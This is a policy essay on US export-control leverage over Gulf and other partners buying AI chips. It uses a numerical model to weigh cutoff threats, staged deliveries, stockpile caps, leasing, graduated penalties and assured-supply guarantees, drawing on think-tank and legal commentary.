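EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving seemingly legitimate companies, relabelled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia. In the $2.5 billion case from March, the three defendants came from Super Micro, an American server maker, and allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector, as Choudhury (2026) reports in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*. If the allegations are true, a threat to cut off Malaysia's chip supply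 would have meant little to these defendants, who had more to fear from prison.

Remote use is easier to punish in proportion, because the operator wants more chips and the supplier can reduce the operator's next allocation. But people disagree about what should count as a breach. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would bar Chinese customers from training advanced models or doing military and intelligence work on exported chips, but they see some benefit in letting them use foreign clouds for other things, because it keeps them dependent. The November 2026 rule instead sets its limit by computing power.

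Theft of model weights is harder to remedy because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Ending chip sales would not recover the copy, though it would limit how many people a government could serve with a stolen model. Ending sales would do even less if a Chinese intelligence service took the file from a careless Emirati host. The weights therefore have to be protected before a theft happens. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) recommends locking the weights of leading models inside secure hardware and keeping access logs that American auditors can check. Just Security warns that protecting weights in the UAE may have become harder since July, when Washington gave up much of its oversight there.

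A full cutoff makes most sense as a response to the seizure of a site, because the act is public, the government is plainly responsible, and *p* is close to 1. But a host in the example that seized a site with American chips worth 250 would lose 248 from a certain cutoff after the first delivery, and only 72 after the fourth. Because the threat of a cutoff would fall short, the supplier would also need to threaten the host's investments abroad or its military protection.

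If one use of the chips is valuable enough to a government, no cutoff will deter it. If a few months of computing would help it build a weapon worth 500 to it, even a certain loss of 248 would not stop it. Limiting the number of chips helps against some such uses. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that Saudi or Emirati companies with more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents would be on track to build data centres large enough for leading AI models. But they think tens of thousands of chips are enough for nuclear weapons modelling, and they consider limits at that level impractical because customers can rent clusters of that size remotely. The American government's El Capitan supercomputer runs advanced nuclear simulations on 44,000 AMD chips. A supplier that seriously fears a particular government would put chips to such a use should not sell it any.

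### Deal terms that preserve leverage

**Staged delivery** is the most direct way to keep something in reserve, and the stages should grow. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the best agreement that the two sides can enforce themselves starts with too little investment and increases it over time, while more of the host's benefits come later. In the chip example, the supplier could send deliveries worth 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160, which add up to the same 500 as the equal deliveries. If a substitute still replaced a fifth of each, the expected loss from a cutoff would be about 137 after the first delivery and 58 after the fourth, so the threat would deter a gain of 50 until the last delivery. Delivering more of the chips later would reduce the deal's discounted value to the partner by about 6 per cent.

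Companies have used this method. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms staged their investments, although this was somewhat less efficient, to have "something new to offer when host authorities pressed in". Imperial Oil cancelled a large tar-sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme, and later resumed it in six stages.

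Staging works only if the partner controls whether it gets the next delivery. Just Security suggested in 2025 that Washington could make future Gulf shipments depend on equal progress in building data centres in the United States. This might help American industry, but a partner could keep every promise and still lose a delivery because a data centre in Texas was connected to power late.

**Limits on stockpiles** prevent a partner from collecting several stages in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes capping each buyer's chip purchases, partly for this reason. If the partner in the example broke the rules with its second delivery already in a warehouse, its expected loss from a cutoff would be about 88 instead of 124. Stockpiling whole accelerators is expensive, though, because idle chips earn nothing while better ones appear. A supplier could ship no more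 chips than the buyer's finished halls can power. It should worry less about spare parts, which are cheap to store and also needed by honest partners.

Leasing lets the supplier keep ownership of the chips, but it can give the customer more incentive to breach. A lessee that refuses to return the chips can also stop paying rent, a saving not available to a buyer that paid in full at the start. Like Vernon's mining company, the supplier also has its own money tied up on the host's land. Advance rent or a large deposit would reduce this problem.

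Having American companies operate the chips gives the supplier leverage over those already installed, and that leverage doesn't shrink as deliveries end. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest making the largest recipients subsidiaries of American companies or joint ventures with them, though they admit that these companies see only part of what customers do. This arrangement would also put more American property where the host country could seize it.

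They would also divide the chips among several competing companies. The supplier could then cut off one offender and send its chips to its rivals without losing sales, so the partner should find the threat easier to believe. The advantage is smaller if the same ruling family controls all the companies. A state could also still try to pool the chips, though Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think that would not be straightforward.

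**Agreed graduated penalties** let a supplier respond without ending the relationship. In the example, the partner would lose 72 if the supplier cancelled only the next delivery. Because this is a much smaller step than a full cutoff, the partner might put the chance of the supplier taking it at 0.8 instead of 0.5, which makes the expected loss about 58. That outweighs a gain of 50 at any point before the last delivery, including after the fourth, when the threat of a full cutoff is too weak to deter the partner at *p* = 0.5.

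War on the Rocks proposes something similar, automatic "snapbacks". The partner's computing quota would fall if forbidden suppliers, staff or countries became involved with the equipment, and would recover once inspectors had verified a remedy. Automatic penalties are more credible because no President has to choose to punish an ally. But they need careful triggers, since a chip that misses a location check may just be broken.

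The Hickenlooper Amendment, which Thomas and Worrall describe, showed the danger of an all-or-nothing penalty in the 1960s. It required the President to suspend aid to any government that took American property and did not meet its legal obligations within six months. The United States applied it once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka (then Ceylon) nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three oil companies. With its aid already gone, Sri Lanka had nothing more to lose, and it took over nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities. The amendment was effectively defunct by 1973.

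### The partner's need for assured supply

A threat to end chip supply deters a partner only if good behaviour makes a cutoff less likely. The supplier's wish to keep that threat therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the partner's wish to know that chips for its data centres will arrive. Still, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that foreign governments will want to avoid any deal that lets Washington end their supply.

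The simple condition leaves this out. A partner may expect to lose its supply even if it keeps every promise, because of an election, a trade dispute or a new demand. What matters is how much a breach increases the risk:

(*p* after a breach − *p* without one) × *L* > *G*.

If the partner in the example sees a 50 per cent chance of a cutoff after a breach and a 30 per cent chance without one, a breach raises the risk by only 20 percentage points. After the first delivery, when the threat is strongest, the expected loss from a breach is 0.2 × 248, or just under 50, so the threat no longer deters a breach that gains the partner 50. If the supplier could reduce the risk to a compliant partner to 5 per cent, the expected loss would rise to about 111. Unpredictable restrictions therefore reduce the supplier's leverage, as would frequent policy changes like those of 2025 and 2026.

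Clear rules are the easiest form of assurance to provide. The Middle East Institute argues that Washington should publish the security and reporting requirements it attached to the Gulf licences of November 2025, so that chipmakers and data-centre companies know what to expect. A deal could go further and list the only grounds for withholding a delivery, set a deadline for the decision, and give the buyer a chance to correct the fault. An outside panel could decide whether a breach had occurred. The supplier would lose some freedom to act on secret intelligence and might want an emergency exception, but a broad one would destroy much of the assurance.

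A physical reserve like the IAEA's uranium bank would work badly for chips, which go out of date in storage. Allied cloud companies could instead guarantee to rent computing capacity to any partner that an agreed body found in good standing. Nobody is known to offer such a guarantee, and it would be expensive when data centres are full. But it would protect a compliant partner from a political cutoff without helping one that had broken its promises.

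Each extra demand makes assurance harder because it gives the partner another way to gain by cheating and the two governments another thing to argue about. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that Washington could make continued access to chips depend on limits on Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. Washington could also ask Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services. In 2024, for instance, G42 gave up its holdings in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, but control passed to a new investment vehicle under the same national security adviser as G42. Officials could argue for years about whether such a transfer would satisfy a limit on Chinese investments.

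The Washington Institute, which works on Middle East policy, warns in a study that partners may see restrictive terms as an infringement of their sovereignty and look for other suppliers, possibly adversaries of the United States. Shortages at Huawei make switching difficult for now. Still, conditions that protect the chips are easier to defend to a partner than unrelated foreign-policy requests.

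### Objections to relying on a cutoff

Larger sales can increase the partner's loss from a cutoff while making the supplier less likely to impose one. Doubling every delivery in the example doubles the partner's loss from a cutoff after the first delivery, to about 495. If the supplier then has so much at stake that *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the partner's expected loss is 99, down from 124 before the doubling. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* says the Gulf states need American technology, while American companies need Gulf energy and capital to expand. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* reports a related fear that if American companies come to train their models on Gulf energy, the Saudis and Emiratis will gain immense long-term leverage.

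Charging for permission creates a similar problem inside the US government, because a government that takes a share of each sale loses income when it stops the trade. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the government's 15 per cent share of H20 revenue as a "pay-to-export" model that dilutes American leverage.

A threat to stop selling permanently is also hard to believe, because both sides would usually gain by resuming trade. Thomas and Worrall acknowledge this weakness in their model, in which the threat of ending all trade enforces the agreement. If the partner in the example expects the supplier to relent after one missed delivery, as it well might after the brief H20 restriction of 2025, its expected loss after the first delivery is 36 instead of 124. This is probably the most serious objection for the American government, since it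 applies from the first day of a deal and better inspections would not resolve it. Graduated penalties avoid it in part because the supplier never has to threaten to stop selling permanently.

Over time, repeated threats give partners a reason to look for other suppliers, as they did with nuclear fuel, but chip suppliers are harder to replace. Each nuclear-related item that the main exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The supplier can therefore use the threat for some years before partners have a real alternative, but each use makes them more willing to pay for one.
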